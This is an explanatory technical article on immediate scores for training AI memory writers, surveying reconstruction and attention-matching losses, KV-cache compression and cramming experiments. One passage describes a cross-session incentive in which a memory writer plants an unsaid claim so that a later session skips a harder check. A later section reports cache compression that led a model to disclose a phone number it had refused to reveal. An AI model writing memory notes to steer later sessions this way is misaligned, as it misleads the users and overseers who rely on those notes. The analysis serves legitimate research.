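# Reconstruction, compression and faithfulness as immediate scores for AI memory

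## What AI memory is and when it can be scored

A large language model produces text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and this window starts empty in every new conversation. AI memory is whatever a system keeps from one conversation and gives back to the model later. Assistants that work with the same person or the same code for months depend on it, and developers have begun to train models specifically to write it.

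Training a model to write memory requires a score. A developer can wait to see how well later work goes with the memory in place, which is slow, or grade the memory against its source material as soon as the model has written it. An immediate grade can check whether another model can rebuild the original from the memory, how much information the memory holds for its length, or whether the original supports the memory's claims. Most experiments with such grades concern compression within one long document or task. Memory that passes between separate conversations is a harder case, and the results apply to it only with some care.

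### A note from Monday to Thursday

Suppose an assistant helps a programmer who maintains a payroll system. On Monday they spend two hours on a bug. The assistant learns that the tests fail unless a local database is running, that the bug was in the rounding of overtime pay, and that the programmer wants to see a plan before the assistant changes any files. It then writes a note of about a hundred words. On Thursday a new conversation starts, and the assistant has only that note from Monday's session.

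Each of these conversations is a session, a period of interaction after which only the stored memory carries over. The model that writes the note is the memory writer, and the model that receives it on Thursday is the reader. They may well be the same model. The source is what the note draws on, here Monday's transcript and any note that Monday's session began with. The writer turns a transcript $x_t$ and an earlier memory $m_{t-1}$ into a new memory $m_t$.

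Claude Code, a programming assistant, already has a memory of this kind, called "auto memory". Anthropic's documentation describes it as plain text files that hold information such as a user's corrections and preferences and project decisions. The program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first, at the start of every conversation. The model opens the more detailed files as needed. Claude chooses what to save based on whether it would be useful in a future conversation.

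That criterion concerns the future, but the writer has only the past to go on. Anthropic's engineering blog likewise says that the model must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026), a survey of memory and compression methods, describes writing to memory as selection under uncertainty about future tasks. Saving too little breaks continuity, while saving too much buries the useful entries in noise.

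Larger systems keep a bank of many entries instead of the payroll assistant's single note, and a retriever picks out the entries that seem relevant to the question. Retrieval does not make up for a poor writer. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a powerful reader cannot reliably infer a fact that the writer never stored.

### Text, vectors and cached activations

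AI memory can take forms other than text. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts existing systems by whether they store memory in readable units such as text entries, in the model's own weights, or in the internal states the model computes as it runs. *MAPLE* (2026) illustrates the difference with a user called Sarah. As text, her preference might read "prefers code examples over prose explanations". A developer could instead train a small set of extra weights until the model gives technical depth to users like her, or the system could keep the internal states from her session.

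A model's internal states are vectors (lists of numbers). As the model reads, it turns each token into vectors and transforms them layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. Some systems train a model to compress a long document into a few summary vectors, which are later placed before new input as if they were words. Others keep activations directly. For every token, a model computes a "key" vector and a "value" vector that it uses when processing later tokens, and it normally saves these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. A full cache keeps all of these vectors, but it grows with the length of the text, so many methods prune or compress it.

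Vectors store a lot of information in little space, but people can't read them. Gou notes that it is hard to determine which facts a latent state preserves, and that a stored cache works only with the model version that produced it. *MAPLE* describes such states as typically lost when a session ends, though some serving systems keep caches for later requests.

A memory's form limits how we can score it. If the memory is text, we can check directly whether the source supports its statements. If it is a vector, a model must first turn it back into text. Testing how well the source can be rebuilt from the memory works for both text and vectors.

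### Losses, gradients and group comparison

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model performed. The gradient gives how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly on its own. A training step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step with new data.

For models that predict text, the usual loss is cross-entropy. It takes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

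$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

A token to which the model assigned probability one half contributes 1 bit, and a token with probability one in a thousand contributes about 10 bits. Low cross-entropy means that the model predicted the text well. If a model's cross-entropy on Monday's transcript is much lower when the note is in its context, the note evidently carries information about Monday.

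When the memory is a vector, the gradient can flow from the loss back through the memory into the writer. A written note blocks the gradient because the writer chooses discrete words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. For such notes, developers use reinforcement learning instead, in which the model samples an output, some procedure assigns it a reward, and training makes outputs with better-than-expected rewards more likely.

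What counts as "expected" is the part that group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) settles. The model produces several outputs for the same input, and the group supplies its own yardstick. An output with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

where std is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the assistant drafts four notes on the Monday session and they score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and training makes the last two more likely and the first two less. Only differences within the group count, so four notes with equal scores teach the model nothing. The comparison also presumes that all four drafts began from the same input, which becomes a problem once memory is involved.

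### Waiting to see whether the note helped

A usefulness reward scores a memory by how well a reader who has it does on later tasks. This is close to what a developer wants, and training on it works. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MEMEX(RL)*, trained an agent to archive and summarise its own history during simulated household tasks. They rewarded success at the end and subtracted penalties for overfull context, redundant tool calls and malformed commands. Success rose from 24.2% to 85.6%, while the peak length of the working context fell from about 16,900 tokens to 9,600. The memory served a single long task, so the result applies to notes between sessions only by analogy. Fei and colleagues trained a model to write memories for conversations that span many sessions, first by having it imitate a larger model and then with reinforcement learning on questions about what it had stored.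 Its average score across four memory systems was 55.5%, against 47.7% for the base model and 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.

It is hard to tell which write deserves the credit. The line about the database might be useful on Thursday, in November, or never. Fei and colleagues observe that most writes in a long history get no direct evidence of their value, because no later question concerns them. Giving every write the final score rewards irrelevant entries that sat beside a good one and punishes correct entries that sat beside a bad one. In Wang and colleagues' training, every segment of a task shares one final reward in this way, and telling good writes from bad ones depends on comparing many attempts.

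*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) explains why those comparisons go wrong across sessions. After one session, parallel attempts have written different memories, so their inputs differ in the next session, but GRPO still ranks them together. A wrong answer after thirty sessions might come from the latest write, from a corrupted entry written much earlier, or from a later edit that overwrote the right one. The reader adds its own uncertainty. If developers train it alongside the writer, answers can improve without the memory improving, which is why Fei and colleagues froze the reader during training.

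Someone also has to supply the later tasks. Fei and colleagues generated about 478,000 questions on individual stretches of conversation and 72,000 that span several stretches, discarded the malformed ones, and then capped the number per stretch to limit the amount of judging. *Uni-Mem* (2026) assigns each question's reward to the events responsible for it, but this requires annotations marking which parts of the dialogue contain the evidence. Gou notes that a reward based only on final answers does not directly constrain faithfulness. Under such a reward, a note that misreports an event gets full credit if it still leads to the right answer.

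Memory "turns the agent's past actions into part of its future environment", as Yan and colleagues put it. They treat this as a difficulty in assigning credit, but it also means that the writer of a memory can be rewarded for influencing later sessions. Suppose the payroll note includes the line "the programmer is satisfied once the tests pass", which nobody said on Monday. If the line leads Thursday's assistant to skip a harder check, and Thursday's reward counts only passing tests and speed, training reinforces the line. A pressure that rewards a memory for its effect on what happens in later sessions is called a cross-session incentive.

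### Scoring the note on Monday

An immediate score is computed when the memory is written, using only the source and the memory. The transcript, the old note and the new note all exist on Monday evening, so the new note can be scored then, without waiting until Thursday. Every note gets its own score.

Discussions of such scores tend to run together three properties that can come apart. A score is *task-agnostic* if its computation refers to no particular later task. It is *immediate* in time if the computation happens when the writer writes. Credit is *local* if training adjusts a write only on that write's own score, which is a fact about the training procedure and not about the score. To see why locality needs separate attention, let $s_k$ be the score of the note from session $k$, and suppose that training credits the note from session $t$ with

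$$\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} s_k$$

where the discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$ credit is local. With $\gamma = 0.9$, Monday's note also collects nine tenths of the score of Thursday's note. Each score is still immediate and task-agnostic, yet the writer now gains on Monday from anything that makes Thursday's session easier to write up.

Yan and colleagues' training includes a step with a different combination. Their program returns to the memory as it stood just before a given session and has the model write that session's entries several times over. It then scores each version at once, by how well a reader using it answers questions about that session, less a penalty for excess length. The score is immediate in time and the credit is local, since every version starts from the same memory and nothing later enters. It is not task-agnostic, because the questions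 are tasks that somebody prepared. (The full method adds a reward from the memory as it stands after the last session, so the training as a whole is not local either.)

*Memory as a Controlled Process* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits credit to the current task but has neither of the other properties. It trains a controller to decide when an agent should consult, merge or prune its memory. The controller receives a reward when the current task succeeds or fails, and all the memory operations in that task share it, with later ones getting more. The next task's outcome doesn't change that reward, so, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, tidying the memory may help later tasks without receiving credit for it.

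Hy-Memory is a mixed case. Fei and colleagues set $\gamma = 0$ for the part of the reward based on recall tests, so a write gets no credit for recall of what later writes stored. But the tests use prepared questions and run only after the writer has processed up to five stretches of conversation. By then, a later write may have deleted what the earlier one stored.

A score can also be available immediately and still be a prediction about later tasks. *When to Forget* (2026) contrasts ratings that a system assigns when it writes an entry with a running statistic that it updates from outcomes each time it retrieves the entry. A-MAC, one of the write-time systems the paper describes, rates candidate entries on utility among other things, and developers can train those ratings. If they fit the ratings to how past entries turned out, each new rating is available immediately but is a forecast of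 the usefulness reward.

To replace the usefulness reward, an immediate score must predict usefulness and remove the cross-session incentive. It predicts usefulness if, among several notes on the same Monday session, the ones that score higher help Thursday's assistant more. It removes the incentive if a writer trained on it has nothing to gain from steering Thursday's session. A score that counted only spelling mistakes, with local credit, would remove the incentive but would barely predict whether the note will help.

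## Activation reconstruction in the Compressive Transformer

In *Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling*, Rae, Potapenko and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) tested immediate scores on a memory made of vectors inside a single network. They built a language model that compresses its older activations instead of discarding them, and compared several ways to train the compressor. One trains it on how well the model predicts later text, while two others score the compressed vectors as soon as they are produced. The model works within one continuous stream of text, so the results apply to memory between sessions only by analogy, but few experiments since have compared the two kinds of training so directly.

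### Recent memory and compressed memory

A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, uses attention to access earlier text. At each position, the network computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of earlier positions. The comparisons give each earlier position a weight, and the weights sum to 1. Attention then returns the weighted average of those positions' value vectors.

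Transformer-XL, a slightly earlier model, processes long text in fixed-size windows. Each layer keeps its activations from previous windows in a memory, and later windows can attend to them. When the memory is full, Transformer-XL discards the oldest activations, while the Compressive Transformer moves them to a second, coarser memory.

Rae and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has a window of 3 tokens, a recent memory of 6 slots, a compressed memory of 6 slots and a compression rate $c$ of 3. When the network is processing tokens 10 to 12, each layer's recent memory holds the activations for tokens 4 to 9, and its compressed memory holds one vector for tokens 1 to 3. When the network moves to the next window, the activations for tokens 10 to 12 enter recent memory and those for tokens 4 to 6 leave it. A compression function turns the three departing vectors into one, which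 is added to compressed memory. Once the six compressed slots are full, they cover 18 tokens, so the layer's twelve stored vectors reach back 24 tokens instead of 12. After that, each new compressed vector permanently replaces the oldest one.

The networks Rae and colleagues trained were larger. Their model for Enwik8, a standard test in which models predict Wikipedia text one character at a time, had 24 layers, a window of 768, a recent memory of 768 and a compressed memory of 1,152, again with $c = 3$. Each step compressed 768 old vectors per layer into 256. The two memories together held 1,920 vectors per layer, covering 4,224 characters.

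Some compression functions are very simple and need no training. Mean pooling averages each group of $c$ neighbouring vectors, and max pooling takes the largest value in each coordinate. The "most-used" method keeps the old vectors that have received the most attention on average and drops the rest. A convolution needs training because it combines each group of neighbours using learned weights.

### Three ways to train the compressor

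The compressor is the memory writer here, and the main network is the reader. The most direct way to train the writer is on the reader's later predictions, using backpropagation through time. If a compressed vector helps to predict a character in a later window, the gradient of the prediction loss can pass back through that window and the compressed memory to the compressor. This is the vector counterpart of a usefulness reward. It takes a lot of computer memory, because the computer has to hold the intermediate results of every window between the compression and its use, and for very old memories there are many such windows.

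Rae and colleagues therefore tried two local losses, which need no later window. The auto-encoding loss measures whether a second network can recover the old memories from the compressed ones:

$$L_{\text{ae}} = \lVert m_{\text{old}} - g(m_{\text{new}}) \rVert_2$$

Here $m_{\text{old}}$ is the batch of departing activations, $m_{\text{new}}$ is their compressed version, and $g$ is a learned decoder that serves as the reconstructor. The loss is the distance between the original activations and their reconstruction. Rae and colleagues call this a lossless objective because it is meant to retain everything.

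The attention-reconstruction loss compares what attention returns from the two versions:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{i} \lVert \text{attn}(h^{(i)}, m^{(i)}_{\text{old}}) - \text{attn}(h^{(i)}, m^{(i)}_{\text{new}}) \rVert_2$$

The sum runs over layers, and $h^{(i)}$ stands for the current window's activations at layer $i$, which supply the queries. Unlike the auto-encoding loss, the attention loss lets the compressor discard whatever the network no longer attends to. For example, if each memory is a single number and attention puts weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on old memories of 2, 4 and 90, it returns 3. One compressed memory with the value 3 gives the same result, so the attention loss is zero even though nothing of the 90 is kept. Under the auto-encoding loss, losing the 90 would be by far the largest error.

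In the Enwik8 setup, the departing memories come from the previous window and the queries from the current one, so the loss measures how the network uses those memories when processing the very next stretch of text. This is a small sample of real later use, available at the moment of compression, so the score draws on slightly more than the source and the memory. The network has also learned its attention by predicting text. DeepMind's *A new model and dataset for long-range memory* (2020), a plain-language account of the work, describes the loss as guiding the compressor to keep task-relevant information, and the task is next-token prediction.

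### The stop-gradient

By default, a compression loss would also train the main network, because the main network produces the activations. Rae and colleagues prevent this with a stop-gradient, which passes values forward unchanged but treats them as constants when gradients are computed. They apply it to the current activations, the old memories and the attention weights, so the compression loss changes only the compressor (and, for auto-encoding, the decoder). The main network still learns from its own prediction loss, with the compressed memories among its inputs.

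"Compressive Transformers for Long-Range Sequence Modelling" keeps gradients from the compression loss out of the main network because, it reports, they prevented the network from learning. It doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that the network could lower this loss by producing activations that are easy to compress, such as nearly identical ones, which would be useless for prediction. Keeping the gradients separate also spares the developer from having to weight the two losses. The separation is relevant to whether a writer can gain by steering its reader, which is a different question from how well the writer compresses.

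### The Enwik8 comparison

Rae and colleagues report the results in bits per character, which is the cross-entropy averaged over characters, so lower is better.

| Compression function | Training of the compressor | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Backpropagation through time | 0.996 |
| Max pooling | None | 0.986 |
| Convolution | Auto-encoding | 0.984 |
| Mean pooling | None | 0.982 |
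| Most-used | None | 0.980 |
| Dilated convolution | Attention reconstruction | 0.977 |
| Convolution | Attention reconstruction | 0.973 |

(A dilated convolution combines vectors that are spaced apart instead of adjacent ones.)

The gaps between the models are small. The five-million-character test portion would compress to about 608 kilobytes using the best model's predictions and 622 using the worst's. The table has no error bars, and each row reports the best of three compression rates. Rae and colleagues also found that updating the weights less often late in training improved their TransformerXL baseline from 0.995 to 0.984 bits per character. That improvement of 0.011 is the same as the gap between the two local losses.

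Auto-encoding did worse than its intuitive appeal would suggest. A convolution can reproduce mean pooling by giving every neighbour equal weight, so a trained convolution should do at least as well if its loss is suitable. The convolution trained to reconstruct the activations scored 0.984, which is 0.002 worse than mean pooling, though that difference could easily be noise. It also only equalled the TransformerXL baseline, which has no compressed memory, although the baseline had more uncompressed memory. Learning to reconstruct the activations therefore brought no visible benefit. The three best results all came from methods that use information about where the network attends, including the most-used method, which doesn't train the compressor.

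Backpropagation through time came last, even though it trains the compressor on the very thing the table measures. But the methods were not compared under equal conditions. Rae and colleagues processed double the sequence length at once and halved the batch size to fit this method into the computer's memory, and their experiments with the update schedule suggest that larger effective batches help. The result shows that training on later prediction was awkward with the methods and hardware of the time, but it is poor evidence that later prediction is the wrong target.

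### A null result in 2024

*TransformerFAM* (Hwang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper, also tested a reconstruction loss. Its model carries 64 memory vectors per layer from one block of 1,024 tokens to the next and updates them at every block, so information can in principle survive indefinitely. The loss compared a block's original outputs with outputs regenerated from the updated memory and the block's own queries, but adding it did not improve performance.

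This result is weak evidence because it is reported in one paragraph, without scores, in an appendix of failed attempts. The training data may also explain it. Hwang and colleagues appended to each long input a request to repeat a randomly chosen stretch of 256 tokens from it. Their model was therefore already being trained to reconstruct text, and a further loss on activations may have added little.

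In the same paper, Hwang and colleagues object to a different stop-gradient. TransformerXL's stop-gradient keeps the prediction loss from reaching back into stored activations, whereas Rae and colleagues' keeps the compression loss out of the main network. Hwang and colleagues tested TransformerXL's by hiding a passkey at the start of a long filler text. With the stop-gradient in place, the model could retrieve the passkey only from within its window, but removing it let the model retrieve the passkey from further back. Their explanation is that a model can't learn which stored information will be useful later unless the later loss can reach the storing step.

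### Repeating the text to score a cache

In 2025 researchers began using reconstruction to shrink the key-value cache of an already trained language model, rather than to train a compressor. They have the model repeat a text and use its attention during the repetition to decide which parts of the cache to keep. Shrinking the cache can save a lot of memory. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *KVzip* that the cache for 120,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes in one 14-billion-parameter model, more than the model's weights.

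KVzip first processes the text normally, which fills the cache. It then feeds the model the instruction to repeat the previous context, followed by the text itself. Since the true text is supplied, the model need not generate anything, and the computation runs in parallel over chunks of about 2,000 tokens. Each cached key-value pair $j$ gets the score

$$s_j = \max_i a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention that position $i$ of the repetition pays to pair $j$. The program keeps the pairs with the highest scores and deletes the rest. This is close in spirit to the most-used method of 2019, except that the attention comes from a staged repetition and not from ordinary reading.

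Kim and colleagues could delete up to 70% of the cache with negligible loss on most of their 12 datasets, which covered question answering, retrieval, code and mathematical reasoning. Methods that choose pairs by their relevance to one question performed worse after deleting just 10% when the same cache had to serve other questions. The reason seems to be that pairs that received high attention while the model repeated the text also tended to receive it during question answering, summarising and reasoning, whereas two different questions about the same text relied on quite different pairs. This is direct evidence that a score computed without any later task can predict usefulness. The setting also resembles memory between sessions in that a single compressed cache serves several separate questions, although the questions always concern the stored text.

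In one example, compression preserved the content of a text but changed the model's behaviour. The text contained a person's phone number, which the model refused to reveal with the full cache but gave with 40% of it. Kim and colleagues suggest that their method kept the pairs needed to reproduce the text and discarded others that the refusal depended on.

Scoring by repetition is also slow. *EchoPress* (2026) reports that KVzip's extra time is 2.1 to 2.2 times that of the initial pass over the text. *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) reduces the computation by using a lightweight scorer to pick out informative tokens and having the model reprocess only those. With 2% of the cache kept, this method beat the next-best one by more than 40 percentage points on a synthetic retrieval test. Kim and colleagues had found that repeating only the first or last tenth of a text gave poor scores, so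 the choice of which part to repeat evidently matters.

### Matching attention

Even with better scores for choosing which cache entries to delete, the remaining entries don't make up for the deleted ones. In *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead build a small set of new entries that produces nearly the same attention as the full cache. Their objective is closely related to the 2019 attention-reconstruction loss, and they distinguish it from methods that try to restore the cached vectors themselves.

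They match two quantities. One is the attention output, as in 2019. The other is the attention mass, the sum of the unnormalised weights that a query $q$ gives to a block of keys:

$$\text{Mass}(q; K) = \sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j)$$

Attention mass matters because the model will later attend to the compressed block together with new text, and the output will be an average of what each would return alone, weighted by mass. If 1,000 keys shrink to 20, the block's share of attention shrinks too, and the new text dominates the output. Zweiger and colleagues correct this by adding a bias to each remaining key's attention score. In the simplest case, where the query is zero and all keys count equally, a bias of $\ln 50$ makes each of the 20 keys count as 50. The Compressive Transformer had no such correction in its local loss, but its main network learned alongside the compressor and could adapt to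 the compressed memories.

The procedure needs no gradient descent. It selects a subset of the original keys, then uses least squares to fit biases that match the masses and then new values that match the outputs. Most of the queries come from having the model repeat the text, as in KVzip, and some come from short synthetic exercises about the text. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.444 with the full cache and 0.104 with no text. The table gives its scores with compressed caches.

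| Share of cache kept | KVzip | Attention matching | Written summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.127 | 0.338 | not reported |
| 5% | 0.220 | 0.416 | 0.219 |
| 10% | 0.411 | 0.428 | 0.283 |
| 20% | 0.438 | 0.435 | not reported |

KVzip and attention matching perform equally well with a fifth of the cache. Under tighter limits, KVzip's performance drops sharply, while attention matching's drops much less. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-KV*, isolated one cause by holding the selected keys fixed at 5% of the cache. Replacing the original values with fitted biases and values reduced the relative error of the attention output on unseen queries from 0.88 to 0.35. *RestoreKV* (2026) instead adds a few learned vectors that summarise the full cache before deletion. At a 5% budget, this raised KVzip's score on a retrieval test from 38.2 to 73.2.

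ARC-KV also returns to the 2019 approach of training a compressor on an attention-reconstruction loss that does not update the reader. Shen and colleagues train a small network to choose keys, reward it for accurate attention outputs on held-out queries, and keep the language model frozen. ARC-KV matched the accuracy of attention matching with 10% of the cache, and cut the time per text from 960 seconds to 37. *The KV-Surgeon* (2026) pursues the same objective by deleting the entries whose removal the remaining ones can best compensate for.

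Training on later output came last in 2019 but has since done better. Cartridges, a 2025 method, optimises a small cache by gradient descent on synthetic conversations about a text, which takes about five GPU-hours for a single article. Zweiger and colleagues beat it at 50-fold compression in a small fraction of the time, but at 100-fold Cartridges did better on a set of long patient records. They attribute this to its ability to search beyond caches that reproduce attention. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) trains its compressor mainly to predict the text that follows, and adds reconstruction as a helper task to speed up learning and preserve detail.

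### When the next query does not exist yet

Most of these tests compress a finished document and then ask questions about it. An agent that searches the web or edits code has to compress each step before it knows what the next step will need, which is closer to the situation of a model writing notes for later use. *Practical Online KV Cache Compaction for LLM Agents* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by shrinking each completed turn to 20% of its length, with no later revision.

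A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 46% of difficult research questions correctly without compression. When Liu and colleagues compressed each turn immediately, using queries from a repetition of that turn, accuracy fell to 31.25% with attention matching and 32.75% with simple deletion. Waiting one turn and using the queries the model produced next raised accuracy to 39.75% and 44%, respectively. Adding the repetition queries to these real ones raised attention matching to 43.25%, so repetition still carried some information.

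One exception that needed little compute was deletion guided only by the query at the marker that closes each turn, which reached 45.25% with no delay. This result did not carry over to a small Gemma model, where the same method scored 21.5%, compared with 27.5% after a one-turn delay and 33% without compression. On a second benchmark, where the agent fills in large tables of facts, the method did no better than repetition for the Qwen model, and both scored far below the delayed version.

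All of this still happened within single tasks. For the payroll assistant, the equivalent of a one-turn delay would be to keep Monday's whole cache until Thursday's conversation is under way and compress it then. The compression could use more information, but the score for Monday's memory would then depend partly on Thursday's task.

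## Rebuilding text from compressed vectors

The Compressive Transformer's auto-encoding loss compared vectors with vectors. A more demanding test gives the compressed vectors to a language model and checks whether it can write out the original text. Researchers have used this test since 2023 to train and grade compressors. However, a memory can pass it almost perfectly and still be of little use to the model that reads it. Most of the experiments again test the model on the compressed passage, not in later sessions.

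### The backward loss and the forward loss

Many later compressors build on the In-Context Autoencoder (ICAE), which Tao Ge and colleagues introduced in 2023. In ICAE, a language model with some extra trainable weights reads a passage followed by a few special tokens. Attention carries information from the passage into these tokens' vectors, and the final vectors become the memory. A frozen language model then receives the vectors in place of the passage. It reconstructs the passage from them during training and reads them as context afterwards.

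ICAE's first phase of training combines two losses, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors*, write as follows:

$$L_{\text{AE}} = -\log P(C \mid M) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{LM}} = -\log P(C' \mid M)$$

Here $C$ is the passage, $C'$ is the text that comes after it, and $M$ is the set of compressed vectors. The auto-encoding loss $L_{\text{AE}}$ is low when the frozen model can predict the passage from the vectors, and the continuation loss $L_{\text{LM}}$ is low when the model can predict what follows. A second phase trains the compressor on questions about passages, using the loss $-\log P(A \mid M, Q)$ for an answer $A$ to a question $Q$.

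The auto-encoding loss is an immediate score because it needs only the source and the memory. It counts every token of the source, whether or not anyone will need it later. Suppose Monday's payroll transcript contains a random 12-digit transaction number. If the memory loses the number, the model has to guess each digit, which adds $12 \log_2 10$, or about 40 bits, to the loss. Losing a short remark such as "show me the plan first" might add less, because its words are easier to guess. Training on this loss therefore pushes the compressor to store whatever is hard to predict, which may not be what is important.

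The continuation loss measures how well the compressed vectors predict later text, so dropping the transaction number doesn't raise the loss if the number never comes up again. However, the loss can't be computed without that later text. In a training corpus, a developer can easily supply it by compressing the first half of a document and holding back the second. For Monday's memory, $C'$ would naturally be Thursday's conversation, which makes the loss similar to the usefulness reward. A developer could instead compress the first hour of Monday's session and predict the second hour. The score would then still be immediate, but it would only reflect what matters later that day.

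### Training without auto-encoding

Liu and colleagues train their compressor, Semantic-Anchor Compression (SAC), on the continuation loss alone before the question-answering phase. SAC divides the passage into equal chunks and uses the middle token of each as an "anchor", marked by a learned vector, instead of adding special tokens. Attention runs in both directions, so an anchor can collect information from the text before and after it. The anchors' keys and values at every layer form the memory. At 15-fold compression, 510 tokens leave 34 anchors.

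They compared SAC with ICAE and two of its successors, 500xCompressor and EPL, training all four on the same data with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. 500xCompressor stores the special tokens' keys and values at every layer instead of only their final vectors. EPL gives the special tokens positions spread evenly through the passage. The table gives each system's BLEU score for reconstructing text (overlap in short runs of words, out of 100) and its F1 score for answering questions at 15-fold compression (word overlap with the correct answer). "Familiar" questions come from the six datasets used in training and "new" ones from six others.

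| System | First-phase training | Reconstruction (BLEU) | Familiar questions (F1) | New questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAE | Both losses | 12.0 | 44.5 | 30.8 |
| 500xCompressor | Both losses | 87.2 | 49.4 | 34.0 |
| EPL | Both losses | 97.5 | 51.5 | 36.7 |
| SAC | Auto-encoding only | 99.9 | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| SAC | Both losses | 98.2 | 51.7 | 37.2 |
| SAC | Continuation only | not reported | 55.0 | 39.3 |
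| Full text | – | – | 71.5 | 52.5 |

SAC beats ICAE by 10.5 points on familiar questions, but most of this lead comes from the architecture. When trained with both losses, as ICAE is, SAC was already 7.2 points ahead, and dropping auto-encoding added another 3.2. SAC's final lead over EPL is 3.4 points, nearly all of it from dropping auto-encoding, since SAC with both losses led EPL by only 0.2 points.

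For SAC, removing auto-encoding improved answers at all three compression ratios (5, 15 and 51) and on both groups of questions. If anything, the comparison favoured auto-encoding, because the models trained without it were not trained on the half of the text set aside for reconstruction. On long documents, auto-encoding slightly improved summaries of meetings but worsened summaries of government reports.

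The result also depends on the architecture. When Liu and colleagues removed auto-encoding from 500xCompressor, its score on familiar questions fell by 2 points at 5-fold compression but rose by 0.4 points at 15-fold and 1.3 points at 51-fold. The architecture probably matters because special tokens start out empty and reconstruction trains them to collect information, whereas SAC's anchors start as words from the passage.

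Among ICAE, 500xCompressor and EPL, the systems that reconstruct text better also answer questions better. But among the versions of SAC, the one trained only to reconstruct copied the text almost perfectly and answered questions worst. Both patterns also hold for familiar questions at the other two compression ratios. So a comparison of finished systems might suggest that reconstruction predicts usefulness, but varying only the training suggests that improving reconstruction can make the vectors less useful.

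Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is capacity: a few vectors can hold only so much, and space spent on a transaction number is not available for anything else. The other concerns the gradients of the two losses. They measured the cosine between them,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g_{\text{AE}} \cdot g_{\text{LM}}}{\lVert g_{\text{AE}} \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{LM}} \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The gradients mostly agreed at the very start of training, but the cosine quickly fell to nearly zero. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that auto-encoding interferes with learning to predict.

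When two gradients are at right angles, a small step that lowers one loss leaves the other almost unchanged. Active conflict would produce a negative cosine, so the gradients alone don't establish it. They do support the claim that, after the earliest stage, learning to reconstruct gives almost no direct help with learning to predict. The evidence that it does harm comes from the ablation, and limited capacity explains that harm better than active conflict does.

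### A vector that makes a model recite

An experiment called cramming compresses text without a trained compressor. For each text, gradient descent adjusts a single input vector until a frozen language model reproduces the text from it. Kuratov and colleagues reported in 2025 that one vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens with nearly perfect accuracy.

That accuracy was measured under teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token given all the correct earlier tokens. Most reconstruction losses, including ICAE's, also use teacher forcing. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could generate the text from their own earlier output instead. With vectors for 512 tokens, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model got 99.0% of tokens right under teacher forcing and 0.2% when generating from its own output. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,568 tokens,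 the corresponding figures were 99.1% and 0.4%.

The few errors came at the start of the texts, where they do the most damage. In the smaller model, the second token was wrong for every text, and the first was wrong for most of them. Teacher forcing replaces a wrong token with the right one before the model predicts the next, so the mistake counts as only one wrong token in 512. A model generating alone has to continue from the mistake, and everything after it goes wrong. In another set of runs, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 99.96% with teacher forcing and 40% without, with a standard deviation of 49 points. Evidently, some texts were reproduced almost completely and others hardly at all.

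Tarasov and colleagues' own method, progressive cramming, adds the text to the vector one token at a time and moves on only when the model predicts every token so far correctly. One vector for the 8-billion-parameter model held about 1,440 tokens on average by this standard. But text generated from such vectors matched only about 70% of the original in two of the models. Training stopped as soon as the correct token scored slightly higher than the next most likely one. Generating step by step slightly changes the order of the arithmetic, which was enough to change some of these predictions. Requiring a larger margin raised the match to 100% in many settings, but the vectors then held fewer tokens.

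These failures come from a weak test of reconstruction, and a developer can fix them with a stricter one. A more serious problem is that vectors that pass the test can make the model worse at other things. Tarasov and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They compressed each question's text into a vector and placed it before the original text, so the model had its usual input plus a vector from which it could reconstruct the same text. The scores with the vector cover only the texts that the model reconstructed perfectly under teacher forcing, more than 95% of the total. Guessing would give a score of 25%.

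| Model | HellaSwag, text only | HellaSwag, vector and text | ARC-Easy, text only | ARC-Easy, vector and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 44.0% | 37.6% | 53.1% | 49.1% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 53.6% | 37.0% | 67.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 40.8% | 63.5% | 43.3% |

Given only the vector, SmolLM2 scored 31% on ARC-Easy. It could reproduce the questions from the vector but could barely answer them.

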